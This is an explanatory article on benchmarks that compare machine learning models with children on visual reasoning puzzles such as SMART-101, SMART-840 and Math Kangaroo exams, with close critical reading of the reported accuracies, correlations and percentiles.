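# Comparing Machine Learning Models with Children on Visual Reasoning Puzzles

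## What a child baseline is

A child baseline is the recorded performance of a stated group of children on a set of puzzles, which researchers compare with the performance of machine learning models. Since 2022, several research groups have tested how well models that take in pictures can reason about them, using the same puzzles that children have solved. One puzzle, from an American mathematics competition for first and second graders, shows a pie dotted with cherries. Some children share the whole pie, each getting one piece with three cherries on it, and the question is how many children there are. A seven-year-old counts the cherries and splits them into threes, so if the pie has 15 cherries, there are five children.

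Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Deep Neural Networks SMARTer than Second Graders?*, built the SMART-101 dataset from 101 puzzles like this one and reported 77% accuracy for second graders and about 20% for neural networks. The 77% is an average over 21 puzzles, taken from the records of a mathematics competition. The 20% is what random guessing among five options would produce, and it comes from 2022 networks tested on kinds of puzzle they had not seen in training. So "worse than second graders" here means that certain networks picked the right option less often than children who took part in the competition. This comparison alone doesn't establish how second graders in general or later models would perform, or why the networks failed.

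### The puzzles and the systems

Most of the tests belong to one of four families. A matrix puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures that follow a pattern, with the bottom right cell left empty. The test taker chooses the picture that completes the pattern. The best-known set, Raven's Progressive Matrices, dates from 1938. *KIVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) describes it as too hard for children under six and therefore uses picture analogies with preschoolers. Each puzzle shows an object before and after a change, such as a toy doubling in size or making a quarter turn. The child then sees a different object and picks, from three pictures, the one in which it has changed in the same way.

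In grid transformation puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This requires more than choosing from a set of options, because the solver has to produce the whole answer cell by cell. The standard collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Models usually receive its grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on, which makes the task less visual than it is on the page. Competition puzzles, like the one with the pie, combine a picture with a written question, and the solver generally needs both. In one, the solver has to count the flowers that lie inside a rectangle but outside a triangle, and a child who looked only at the picture would not know what to count.

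Two kinds of system have been tested on these puzzles. Cherian and colleagues trained networks specifically for them, using programs to turn each of their 101 puzzles into 2,000 variants with new numbers, shapes and wording. The networks learned from most of these variants. Later studies mostly use general vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, without special training on the puzzles. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) ruled out training on the problems because the children had presumably not seen them beforehand either. This is fairer to the children only if the problems were not already in the VLMs' training data, which the companies that build the leading models do not publish.

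### Where the children's figure comes from

The easiest source of a child baseline is the record of a test that children have already taken. Math Kangaroo, the competition behind the pie puzzle, sets a 75-minute multiple-choice exam for each pair of school grades, and its American organisers have given researchers the share of entrants who solved each problem. From 2020 to 2024, these data covered nearly 30,000 children a year across all grades, far more than a laboratory could test. But the researchers did not choose who sat the exam, and children who enter a mathematics competition are probably better at such problems than their classmates. Nobody has measured how much better in these studies.

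Other teams test children themselves. Yiu and colleagues recruited 42 children aged three to five through early childhood centres and an online research platform. Each child did a practice item with feedback. Those who failed it three times did not continue, and the rest answered ten items and received stickers. The researchers know who these children were and what instructions they heard, and they could give the models the same items, but the sample is small. The human score in *KidVis* (2026), about 95 out of 100, comes from only three children aged six and seven. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle approach, reusing the answers of 1,547 children from an open project on child development.

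Researchers can use norms and age labels as a baseline without testing any more children. A standardised test comes with norms, which are tables of how a reference sample of each age scored, and a researcher can look up a model's score in them as a school psychologist would look up a child's. This approach predates VLMs. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) gave an AI system a test for young children to identify where such systems fell short of 4- to 8-year-olds. Some recent benchmarks also state a model's score as an age.

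An age label such as "for ages 6 to 8" is looser than a norm because it records whom the puzzle's writers had in mind, not how children performed. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2022 paper that their claim to have controlled for difficulty relies on these intended ages. Children in the intended group do not always do well. First graders who took the Math Kangaroo exams for grades 1 and 2 answered only 58.8% of the questions correctly.

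### Why children

Adults get nearly every simple puzzle right, so their scores cannot show which puzzles are harder or how far a lower-scoring model is below adult ability. Children are a more useful comparison for these puzzles, even though adults would be easier to recruit.

Children also develop abilities in a roughly known order. A twelfth grader can presumably do what a first grader can, so a model that reasons as people do should do better on exams for lower grades than on those for higher grades. Cherian and colleagues based their 2024 comparison on that expectation. Yiu and colleagues similarly used the finding that children notice changes in colour and size before they can handle number and orientation.

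Children are also a useful baseline because they have had less schooling than adults. *BabyVision* (2026) starts from the observation that much of human vision develops before language, and collects tasks that children between 3 and 12 can do with little help from words. *KidVis* tested three children aged six and seven, and argues that the visual cortex is largely mature by then while children still have few stored facts to rely on. If a model that can discuss university physics fails at such a task, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the failure.

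Another reason to compare models with children is that developmental psychologists have spent decades working out how to test what a subject understands when the subject cannot explain it. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, proposes using their techniques to study what lies behind a model's answers. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, tried this by giving LaMDA, a text-only model from Google, twelve classic child experiments rewritten as text. One of the experiments involves a "blicket", a word psychologists invented so that no child would have heard it before. In pilot runs, LaMDA's answers cited the published papers, so the researchers changed the names, objects and colours throughout, replacing "blicket" with "zerpda".

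In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 conference keynote, Santa Fe Institute computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that a test can measure an ability well in people but rest on assumptions that fail for machines. A child who completes a matrix has probably not seen thousands of matrices, but a model may have, or it may pick up on some accidental regularity in the answer options. Mitchell still recommends borrowing from developmental psychology, but wants researchers to adopt its controls and its repeated attempts to find other explanations for a result, not just its test items.

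The argument from order is weaker for a related reason. Children build later skills on earlier ones, but a model may be trained on first-grade and university material together, so there is no strong reason to expect it to master the easy material first. A model that passes the twelfth-grade exam and fails the first-grade one is odd by human standards, but those standards assume an order of learning that the model may not have followed.

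Children are a less stable standard than the word "baseline" suggests. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), a project that trains a small model on recordings made from infants' point of view, acknowledges that young children develop at very different rates and that psychologists disagree about how to measure development. Kosoy and colleagues unknowingly relied on an uncertain baseline when they tested LaMDA. The model scored 5 out of 5 on a task where it had to prefer a helpful character to an obstructive one, as infants did in a well-known 2007 experiment. Mitchell recounts that in 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the infant experiment and found no significant preference, so LaMDA may have matched a preference that infants don't have.

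### Reading the numbers

Accuracy is the share of items a test taker gets right, so 18 out of 24 is 75%. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. Chance is 20% with five options, 25% with four and 50% with two. A score of 40% is therefore twice chance on a Math Kangaroo exam, where each question has five options, but below chance on a task with two options. On a grid puzzle, where the solver has to build the answer, chance is practically zero.

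In the simplest version, an item's difficulty is the share of a group who solve it. If 60 out of 100 children solve an item, its difficulty is 0.6. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier item.

A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they move in perfect step). Researchers often compute it between how hard each item is for children and how a model does on the same items. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main VLM of 2024, Cherian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 with first graders and 0.16 with second graders. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two lists have in common, here 2 to 3%, so knowing how many children solved a problem barely helps predict whether GPT-4o will.

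The standard error is the amount by which a figure would typically shift if researchers repeated the study with a fresh sample. For an average over children, it is the spread of their scores divided by the square root of the number of children. If scores typically lie about 10 points from the average, the standard error is 1.5 points with 42 children and 5.8 points with three. The true average usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so with three children the range is more than 20 points wide. In practice it is wider still, because three children are too few to show how much children's scores differ.

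The problems are a sample too. The two correlations for GPT-4o are based on 120 problems, so each has a standard error of roughly 0.09, and neither is clearly different from zero.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A headline that a model "reasons like a six-year-old" could mean several things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

A comparison with six-year-olds could be about whether the model scores higher, lower or about the same. Accuracy is enough to answer that, provided the model and the children were given the same items under similar enough conditions.

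Performing like a child could also mean finding the same items hard. Equal scores do not imply this, because a child and a model can each solve six items out of ten and have only two in common. To check, researchers need results for every item, but most benchmarks report only the total. Tan and colleagues also compare which wrong answers children and models choose, since two test takers who miss the same item may have made different mistakes.

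Or it could mean that the model solves the puzzles the same way children do. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) raises the general question of whether a model that passes a human test for an ability has that ability. If a model worked as children do, it should find the same items hard, so a near-zero correlation between item difficulty for the model and for children counts against the idea. A high correlation does not establish it, because an item can be hard for two solvers for unrelated reasons. Yiu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 made more errors on the kinds of analogy where children made more, but cautioned that this does not imply that the two function alike.

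Asking for the rule as well as the answer gives more direct evidence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with models and adults on 480 simple grid puzzles. In one puzzle the answer is whichever colour is in the middle of the input, and one participant gave roughly that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly, but its rule was to list the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Across the whole set, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% right with the grids supplied as digits, and the adults, who saw coloured images, got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples. For the adults the share was about 7%, though the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules that people gave.

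## SMART-101 and the competition scores of first and second graders

The second graders' 77% and the neural networks' 20% are both based on a school competition called Math Kangaroo. It began in France in 1991 and has run in the United States every year since 1998, for grades 1 to 12. More than 35,000 American students took part in 2022 and nearly 45,000 in 2024. First and second graders take the same exam, which has 24 five-option questions and lasts 75 minutes, or about three minutes per question.

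The first eight questions usually take one step to solve and are worth 3 points each. The next eight take two or three steps and are worth 4 points each, and the last eight, the hardest, are worth 5. These points make up a child's total in the competition, but Cherian and colleagues counted every question equally in their 2022 comparison.

### From 101 puzzles to 202,000

The 101 puzzles in SMART-101 come from the first- and second-grade exams of 2012 to 2021. Most are from the first 16 questions, so the hardest third of the exam is largely missing. The neural networks of 2022 needed far more than 101 examples to learn from, so Cherian and colleagues used programs to build variants of each puzzle from scratch. They avoided flipping or rotating existing images, a common way to get more training data, because flipping a picture can spoil a question about which way something faces, and rotating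 a circle doesn't change it. Some programs took 15 minutes to write and others three or four days, and together they produced 202,000 variants.

In one of the original puzzles, a bee collects pollen from the flowers inside a rectangle but outside a triangle. A child has to count these flowers. The options are 9, 10, 13, 17 and 20, and the answer is 9.

The program for this puzzle picks two shapes and gives them random sizes and positions. It scatters flower icons over the picture so that none sits on an edge, chooses "inside" or "outside", writes the question and computes the answer. One variant is about the flowers inside both a rectangle and a circle, another is about those inside the circle but outside the rectangle, and a third is about those outside both a circle and a triangle. The programs also vary the wording by using several sentence templates and swapping in synonyms. A child who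 understood the original puzzle could solve all of these by the same method.

### Four ways to split the puzzles

A network's score on these variants depends heavily on what it was trained on. Cherian and colleagues therefore divided the data into training and test sets in four ways, which they call splits.

The instance split is the easiest because the network is tested on new variants of puzzles it has trained on. For every puzzle, it trains on 1,600 variants and is tested on 300 others. The remaining 100 are used to check progress during training.

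In the answer split, the researchers find the median answer to each puzzle and remove every variant with that answer from the training set. If the median for the flower puzzle were 9, the network would train on pictures with eight flowers and pictures with ten, and be tested only on pictures with nine.

The puzzle split is closest to the children's situation. The network is trained on 77 puzzles and tested on 21 others, with the remaining three used to check progress. The few-shot split uses the same 21 test puzzles but adds ten variants of each to the training set.

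### Two ways to score an answer

The networks received the picture and the question and had to produce an answer, such as a number, which the researchers then compared with the five options. Solution accuracy counts only answers that are exactly right. Option accuracy also counts an answer if the option nearest to it is the correct one.

Suppose a network answers 8 to the bee puzzle. The nearest option is 9, which is correct, so the answer counts as right for option accuracy but wrong for solution accuracy. An answer of 3 would be scored the same way, because 9 is the smallest option.

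This leniency does little to help a network that ignores the picture. Always giving a puzzle's most common answer earned about 21% option accuracy, close to the 20% expected from guessing. But option accuracy can count a network's wrong answer as correct. It is still the better score to compare with the children's, because they also chose from five options. A child who counts eight flowers and sees that 8 is not an option can count again or settle for 9.

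### Results on new and practised puzzles

On the 21 puzzles of the puzzle split, children averaged 77.1%, while the eight networks' average option accuracy ranged from 18.9% to 24.1%. The best was CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. It scored four points above chance, which could easily be luck with only 21 puzzles. None of the eight networks got above 12% in solution accuracy.

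The children's average ranged from 64.5% on algebra puzzles to 90.4% on measurement, though the measurement figure comes from a single puzzle. Leaving out the hardest exam questions probably raised the children's scores. First graders averaged 75% on a partly different set of 23 puzzles with exam records from 2020 and 2021, but 58.8% on the complete exams of 2020 to 2024.

The network that performed best after training combined ResNet-50, an image recognition network, with BERT, a language model from Google. Its results on the four splits were as follows.

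| Split | What the network had practised | Solution accuracy | Option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 1,600 variants of each test puzzle | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Few-shot | Other puzzles, plus ten variants of each test puzzle | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Puzzle | Other puzzles only | 11.7% | 18.9% |
| Answer | Variants of each test puzzle with other answers | 0.2% | 10.2% |

Option accuracy in the few-shot split rose substantially, to 33.4%, when training included 100 variants of each test puzzle instead of ten. The amount of training also matters. In *Smart Vision-Language Reasoners*, Roberts and Roberts (2024) trained a similar baseline on familiar puzzles, but with fewer variants and only three passes through them. It scored 17.1%, and their improved design scored 21.6%. Neither score is comparable with the 2022 results, which came from up to 100 passes.

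The network did learn something from the pictures. When Cherian and colleagues removed the images, leaving only the questions, option accuracy on the instance split fell from 50.2% to 23.2%.

But the results on the answer split suggest that the network had not learned to count the way a child does. A child who can count eight flowers and ten flowers can also count nine. The network almost never produced an answer that was missing from its training, and its option accuracy fell below chance. Part of the reason is that this version chose from a list of possible answers, and training had never rewarded it for choosing the missing one. Cherian and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They also tried a version that produces a number on a continuous scale, so it can give answers between those it saw in training. That version did better, with 23.4% option accuracy, but it had scored 43.8% on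 the instance split, so withholding one answer per puzzle still cut its score by nearly half.

In their conclusion, the researchers compare the children's 77% with the trained network's 43% and call the network's result surprisingly low. But the 43% is the network's solution accuracy, and the figure that corresponds to the children's score is 50%, so the gap is 27 points rather than 34. Even this comparison is rough, because the network's average covers all 101 puzzles and the children's covers only 21.

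### Puzzle by puzzle

Cherian and colleagues also compared children with a trained network on the 23 puzzles with exam records. The network was ResNet-50 with a simpler word representation than BERT, trained on the instance split. It beat the children on six of the puzzles, five of which needed only one step. Its average solution accuracy was about 40%, compared with 80% for second graders.

Few of the individual puzzles had scores near that 40%. The network solved nearly every variant of some puzzles and did very poorly on others. It scored 0% on a code-breaking puzzle, where every element of the answer sequence has to be right, even after practising that exact type of puzzle 1,600 times. A child doesn't need that much practice to break a code.

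The researchers checked whether the network did better on the puzzles that more children solved. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. They were nearly 0.3 for one-step puzzles and around 0.1 to 0.2 for puzzles with two or three steps when measured by option accuracy. Cherian and colleagues read this as a possible sign that what people consider difficult differs from what is hard for a network to learn. But with only 23 puzzles, each overall correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, and dividing the puzzles into two groups makes the estimates even less precise. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

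### Was the comparison fair?

Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that the children had never seen the exact puzzles, while the network had trained on some 1,600 variants of each. They explain that the networks fail almost entirely without this training, and that they wanted to know whether an AI system could acquire the children's skills at all. Training on the variants gives a plausible best case for the network.

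This is a good defence of the comparison on the puzzles where the network did worse than the children, because so much practice can't explain a lower score. But it doesn't cover the six puzzles where the network did better, since nobody knows how the children would have done after 1,600 rounds of the same puzzle, or even after ten.

The other difference they mention is that the network took 300 test variants of each puzzle, while each child took only one version. Averaging over 300 variants makes the network's figure steadier without raising or lowering it. The comparison depends more on whether the variants are as hard as the original, which is the only version the children saw. One original puzzle is to count the routes a boy can take from one circle to another in exactly four jumps, and it has variants with two and seven jumps. A village puzzle with 12 houses has variants with 6 and 30.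 Cherian and colleagues say they reviewed the programs' output for difficulty, but they had no children try the variants, so no measurement confirms that they are as hard as the originals.

The pictures may also have been harder to read for the networks than for the children, who had the exam paper in front of them. The researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, the size most of the networks expected. Nearly half of the puzzles have text or answer options inside the picture, and resizing may have made some of that content hard to make out.

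None of the path-tracing puzzles chosen for SMART-101 appeared in the 2020 and 2021 exam records, so the researchers took the children's path-tracing score from elsewhere in Math Kangaroo. According to a footnote, those children worked in a practice mode that is "slightly different from an exam setting". If they had more time or could try again, their scores would be higher than in the exam. The 77% therefore combines results from two kinds of test, and it comes from children who had chosen to take part. These problems probably don't explain a gap of more than 50 points on unseen puzzles, but they make the 77% a poor basis for judging a model that scores 70% or 80%.

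### Later models

Cherian and colleagues also tested chatbots on 11 puzzles that can be solved without the picture. They typed in the question and the options, and repeated each puzzle ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. ChatGPT, tested in December 2022 with GPT-3.5, averaged 36.4%. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tested in March 2023 with GPT-4, reached 35.5% in its "precise" mode, and Google's Bard got 12.7%.

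One puzzle asks how many flowers two rubies are worth in a country where people trade three sapphires for a ruby and one sapphire for two flowers. In one attempt, Bing's "creative" mode correctly worked out 12, then deducted two flowers as a fee for the trader and answered 10. The researchers had a children's score for only one of the 11 puzzles, too little to conclude that second graders also did better than the chatbots. On that puzzle, 60.4% of the children were right, while ChatGPT was right in four of ten attempts and Bing's "precise" mode in nine.

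These networks and chatbots are now outdated. The next results came from two public challenges in which teams trained systems on SMART-101 and submitted them for testing on private puzzles. According to the MAR workshop's *About MAR 2024* (2024), one aim of the second challenge was to find out whether current AI was at least better than second graders. Its organisers included Cherian and a representative of Math Kangaroo USA.

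Wu, Yang and colleagues reported 24.3% in the first challenge, against 18.7% for the baseline network (*Solution for SMART-101 Challenge of ICCV Multi-modal Algorithmic Reasoning Task 2023*, 2023). They used BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, and gave it a list of the objects and text that other programs had found in each picture. The test had about 100 puzzles, so the improvement is five or six more correct answers, and each score has a standard error of around four points.

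Ahn, Park and colleagues (2024) won the 2024 challenge with the system described in *Solution for SMART-101 Challenge of CVPR Multi-modal Algorithmic Reasoning Task 2024*. They had one model write detailed descriptions of the pictures for another, which they had also trained on about 118,000 questions from other datasets. The system reached 29.5% option accuracy on the 21 public test puzzles and 27.1 on the private set's score, which weights puzzles by difficulty. The runners-up, Zhang and Liu (2024), reported 26.1% on the public puzzles and 28 on the private ones in *Integrating Text and Image Pre-training for Multi-modal Algorithmic Reasoning*, and described their results as close to random selection.

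By June 2024, the best challenge entry was still almost 50 points behind the children on the public puzzles. But the teams used open models that they could retrain on a few graphics processors, so their results don't show what the strongest commercial models of 2024 could have done. Nobody seems to have published SMART-101 scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and the older scores are a poor guide to how those models would do. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), which uses a different set of visual tests, reports a score of 21.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 and 55.9 for its GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

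## SMART-840 and Math Kangaroo results from grades 1 to 12

In 2024, Cherian and colleagues extended the comparison from the exam for grades 1 and 2 to all twelve grades, and tested general VLMs without training them on the puzzles. Their second dataset, SMART-840, contains every problem from the American Math Kangaroo exams of 2020 to 2024. Because they used whole exams, they could not favour the models or the children through their choice of problems. SMART-840 also includes the hardest third of each exam, which SMART-101 mostly lacked.

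The exams have 24 problems up to grade 4 and 30 from grade 5, so five years of exams contain 240 problems for grades 1 to 4 and 600 for grades 5 to 12. Most of the nearly 30,000 entrants a year were in grades 1 to 8. The number of entrants dropped below 1,000 in grades 9 to 12, perhaps because older students have other competitions to enter.

The main models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3, all leading VLMs of 2024. The researchers gave each model the text of a problem, any picture that came with it, and instructions to explain its steps and finish with one of the five options. When they asked for the answer alone, GPT-4o's accuracy on problems about numbers fell from 49.5% to 17.6%, slightly below chance. Each model got every problem at least twice, and GPT-4o got each about five times. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if the model refused to answer,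 chose two options or gave no option that the software could find.

### Scores by grade

Children's average scores ranged from 58.8% in grade 1 to 70.1% in grade 4. Scores don't rise steadily with age because each exam is designed for specific grades. When two grades take the same exam, the older children do better, but the gap shrinks from 9 points between grades 1 and 2 to less than one point between grades 11 and 12.

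GPT-4o averaged 42%, Claude 3 Opus 38% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 32%. A model that the researchers call Claude-3 Sonnet did best, averaging about 46.6% across the six exams. It was probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since they describe it as more recent than Opus. Four smaller open models scored between 8% and 19%, below the 20% expected from guessing, but many of their replies contained no valid option.

In their introduction, Cherian and colleagues say the models scored nearly 30 to 40 points below children on the exams for younger children and 10 to 20 points below in high school. But in their results for grades 1 to 4, only the weaker models had gaps that large. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 33 to 43 points behind the children, GPT-4o was 17 to 32 points behind, and Claude-3 Sonnet was 7 to 22 points behind. Claude-3 Sonnet came closest to the children in first grade, even though the introduction describes larger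 gaps for younger children.

### Pictures and text

The claim that drew the most attention is that models do better on exams for older children, which would be very strange in a child. GPT-4o's score rose from about 42% on the exam for grades 1 and 2 to 50% on the one for grades 11 and 12, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 26% to 41%. Claude-3 Sonnet's score did not rise: it was 52% on the exam for the youngest children and 50% on the one for the oldest, with a dip in between.

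But the exams also differ in how many of their problems have pictures. These are GPT-4o's results after the researchers checked its replies by hand.

| Grades | Problems with pictures | GPT-4o, with pictures | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o, whole exam | Children, younger and older grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 36% | 92% | 42.5% | 58.8%, 67.6% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 30% | 72% | 36.7% | 62.3%, 70.1% |
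| 5–6 | 83% | 31% | 58% | 36.0% | 59.1%, 65.4% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 38% | 62% | 46.7% | 59.7%, 64.3% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 32% | 56% | 43.3% | 64.2%, 69.3% |
| 11–12 | 49% | 33% | 66% | 50.0% | 64.9%, 65.6% |

The problem counts here are calculated from the published percentages. For grades 1 and 2, 107 of the 120 problems have pictures. GPT-4o solved 39 of those and 12 of the 13 text-only problems, for a total of 51 of 120 (42.5%). For grades 11 and 12, only 73 of the 150 problems have pictures. GPT-4o solved 24 of those and 51 of the 77 text-only problems, for a total of 75 of 150 (50%).

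GPT-4o did worse on both kinds of problem on the exam for grades 11 and 12 than on the one for grades 1 and 2. Its total score was still higher because the exam for grades 11 and 12 has far more problems without pictures, which GPT-4o is better at. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If that exam had the same proportion of picture problems as the one for grades 1 and 2, and GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would score about 36.5%, 6 points lower than it scored on the exam for grades 1 and 2.

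Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 19.6% and 21.8% on problems with pictures in all six exams, about what guessing would produce. Its overall score was 15 points higher on the exam for the oldest students than on the one for the youngest only because the share of text-only problems rose from a tenth to half.

This calculation removes the evidence that GPT-4o and Gemini improve with grade level, but it doesn't establish that the exams get harder for GPT-4o in higher grades. The fall from 36% to 33% on pictures could easily be due to chance. The fall from 92% to 66% on text is larger, but the 92% comes from 13 problems, and one more mistake would have made it 85%.

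Cherian and colleagues mention the growing number of text-only problems as a possible explanation, but they still find it unsettling that the models struggle with simple geometry and logic. The breakdown by problem type supports their concern. Second graders solved 68% of the problems with pictures on their exam, nearly twice GPT-4o's share. Across the six exams, children did about equally well on both kinds of problem, solving 65 to 71% of those with pictures and 64 to 71% of those with only text.

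In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which could not take images, solved 233 of the 259 text-only problems (90%) and scored higher than the children at every level.

On the first problem of the 2020 exam for grades 1 and 2, GPT-4o did the arithmetic correctly but started from the wrong position in the picture. A kangaroo climbs three steps of a staircase each time a rabbit comes down two, and students must find the step where they meet. GPT-4o put the kangaroo on step 1 and the rabbit on step 10. From those positions they never meet, because after two moves the kangaroo is on step 7 and the rabbit is on step 6. Its response flagged the mismatch, became increasingly garbled over several sentences, and ended with the answer 7. The correct answer is 6, which works if the kangaroo starts at the foot of the stairs.

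Later studies found that models had the same weakness on other countries' versions of the competition. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used questions from four countries and found that models make too little use of diagrams. Math Kangaroo USA's website summarises a 2025 study of Serbian and English problems, which also found that AI tools were better with text and weaker in geometry and logic.

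However, the largest follow-up suggests that the mix of problems is not the whole explanation. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) collected 1,747 problems from the Catalan competitions of 2007 to 2024, about half of them with figures. Most of the VLMs they tested did better on figure problems at higher levels, and the pattern was strongest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On text-only problems, performance tended to fall as the level rose.

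The researchers examined the problems for an explanation. The difficulty of problems for younger children is mostly in the picture, while problems for older children pair the picture with a text that calls for more abstract reasoning, which current models can often do without relying on the image. If that is right, problems with pictures are a different kind of task at age 10 than at age 17, and separating them from text-only problems only partly corrects for this difference.

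### Do models and children find the same problems hard?

Cherian and colleagues also compared results problem by problem, using a difficulty index defined as the share of attempts that were correct. GPT-4o's right and wrong answers correlated with this index at around 0.15 in grades 1 to 4, about zero in grades 5 and 6, and between 0.20 and 0.26 in grades 9 to 12. The abstract reports no significant correlation, but with 150 problems per exam the standard error is about 0.08, so the high school correlations are weak but clearly above zero.

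Even a typical child's answers would not correlate closely with the share of children who solve each problem, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a child's chance of solving each problem equals that share, and the shares average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The child's right and wrong answers then have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, and their expected correlation with the shares is 0.2 divided by 0.49, or about 0.41. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.26 in grade 12 is closer to a typical child's than a comparison with the maximum of 1 suggests.

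The discrimination index measures how well a problem separates strong children from weak ones. The researchers ranked entrants by total score and subtracted the success rate of the bottom fifth from that of the top fifth. If 90% of the strong children and 40% of the weak ones solve a problem, its index is 0.5. If everyone solves it, or everyone guesses, the index is about zero.

The correlations between this index and the models' answers ran from −0.25 to 0.17, and most were slightly negative. Cherian and colleagues infer that models more easily solve problems whose answers can be picked out without much reasoning. There may be a simpler explanation, because problems that nearly all children solve also have a low index. A model that gets these easy problems right can produce a negative correlation without using a shortcut. A bright child's answers might show the same pattern, but the researchers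 don't report the correlation for a group of children to compare with the models' values.

Two of their other measures are harder to interpret. One is the entropy of the children's answers, which is high when children spread their choices across the options and low when most choose the same one. Its correlations with the models' answers were mostly negative, down to −0.26, and the researchers conclude that models are not much confused by the problems that confuse children. But if a right answer counts as 1, as it does in their other calculations, a negative correlation means models were right less often where the children disagreed, which would be a sign that children and models found the same problems hard.

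The entropy correlations support this interpretation because they are close in size to the difficulty correlations but opposite in sign. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the exam for the youngest children, the correlations are −0.26 for entropy and 0.23 to 0.27 for difficulty.

The other measure is the time children took. The researchers report, with surprise, that models did slightly better on problems that took children longer. They don't state whether they coded slow problems as 1 or 0, so it is unclear whether the weak negative correlations support this claim.

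Torres-Camps and colleagues repeated several of these calculations with the 2024 Catalan exams and did not find the same patterns. Their correlations with children's difficulty ranged from −0.57 to 0.92, depending on the model and level. They had 114 problems over eight levels, or about 14 per level, so each correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Such scattered correlations are weak evidence for their conclusion that models and students may reason in fundamentally different ways.

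### Problems that children leave blank

The children's percentages in SMART-840 would probably be lower if the researchers had scored the children the way they scored the models. For each problem, Cherian and colleagues divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts, then averaged over the problems. They don't say whether a blank counted as an attempt, but in the ordinary sense of the word it would not.

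Suppose 100 children sit an exam and 40 of them leave the last problem blank. If 30 of the other 60 answer correctly, the success rate is 50% among those who answered but 30% among all entrants. For a model, however, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

How much this raised the children's averages depends on how many answers they left blank, which the researchers don't report. The American competition doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so most blanks are probably due to lack of time. If children left one answer in ten blank, evenly across the problems, their overall average would fall from 64% to about 58%. GPT-4o's 42% would still be well below that, but the first graders' average would fall from 59% to 53%, about level with Claude-3 Sonnet's 52% on the exam for the youngest children.

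In Catalonia the problem is more serious, because the competition penalises wrong answers and encourages children to leave blank any question they can't answer. Torres-Camps and colleagues therefore gave each child a fifth of a point per blank, which is what guessing among five options would earn on average. In the example above, the 40 blanks would be worth 8 correct answers, and the result would be 38%. This gives a fairer comparison with models that always have to choose, although a child who can rule out two or three options would do better than one in five by guessing.

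### Rank among the children

Cherian and colleagues also worked out where each model would have placed in the 2024 competition, because an average doesn't show how many children a model beats. They added up each model's points, with harder problems worth more, and compared the total with the children's totals.

Claude-3 Sonnet scored at the 71st percentile of first graders, although its accuracy on this exam over the five years was 52%, compared with the first graders' average of 59%. It can rank above most of the children despite its lower accuracy because the percentile comes from a single year and is based on points. A blank answer earns no points but is probably left out of the accuracy figure.

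The result also depends on which children the models are compared with. Second graders take the same exam, and the same score was only at the 46th percentile among them. GPT-4o scored at the 57th percentile among first graders and the 30th among second graders. Across all grades, Claude-3 Sonnet ranged from the 8th percentile in grade 6 to the 73rd in grade 9.

The researchers conclude that models rank far below children, noting that no model achieved a national rank better than the thirties. Claude-3 Sonnet ranked 41st among thousands of first graders but was at the 71st percentile, which is possible only if all children with the same score share one rank. A rank of 41 therefore means the 41st-highest score. The percentiles are the better guide, and several are above 50.

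### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Catalan data allow a similar comparison with stronger models. They cover more than 68,000 participants aged 10 to 18 in the 2024 competition. The percentiles below are for problems in English. Level 0 is for the youngest children and level 7 is for the oldest.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
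| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 47.3 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 61.8 |

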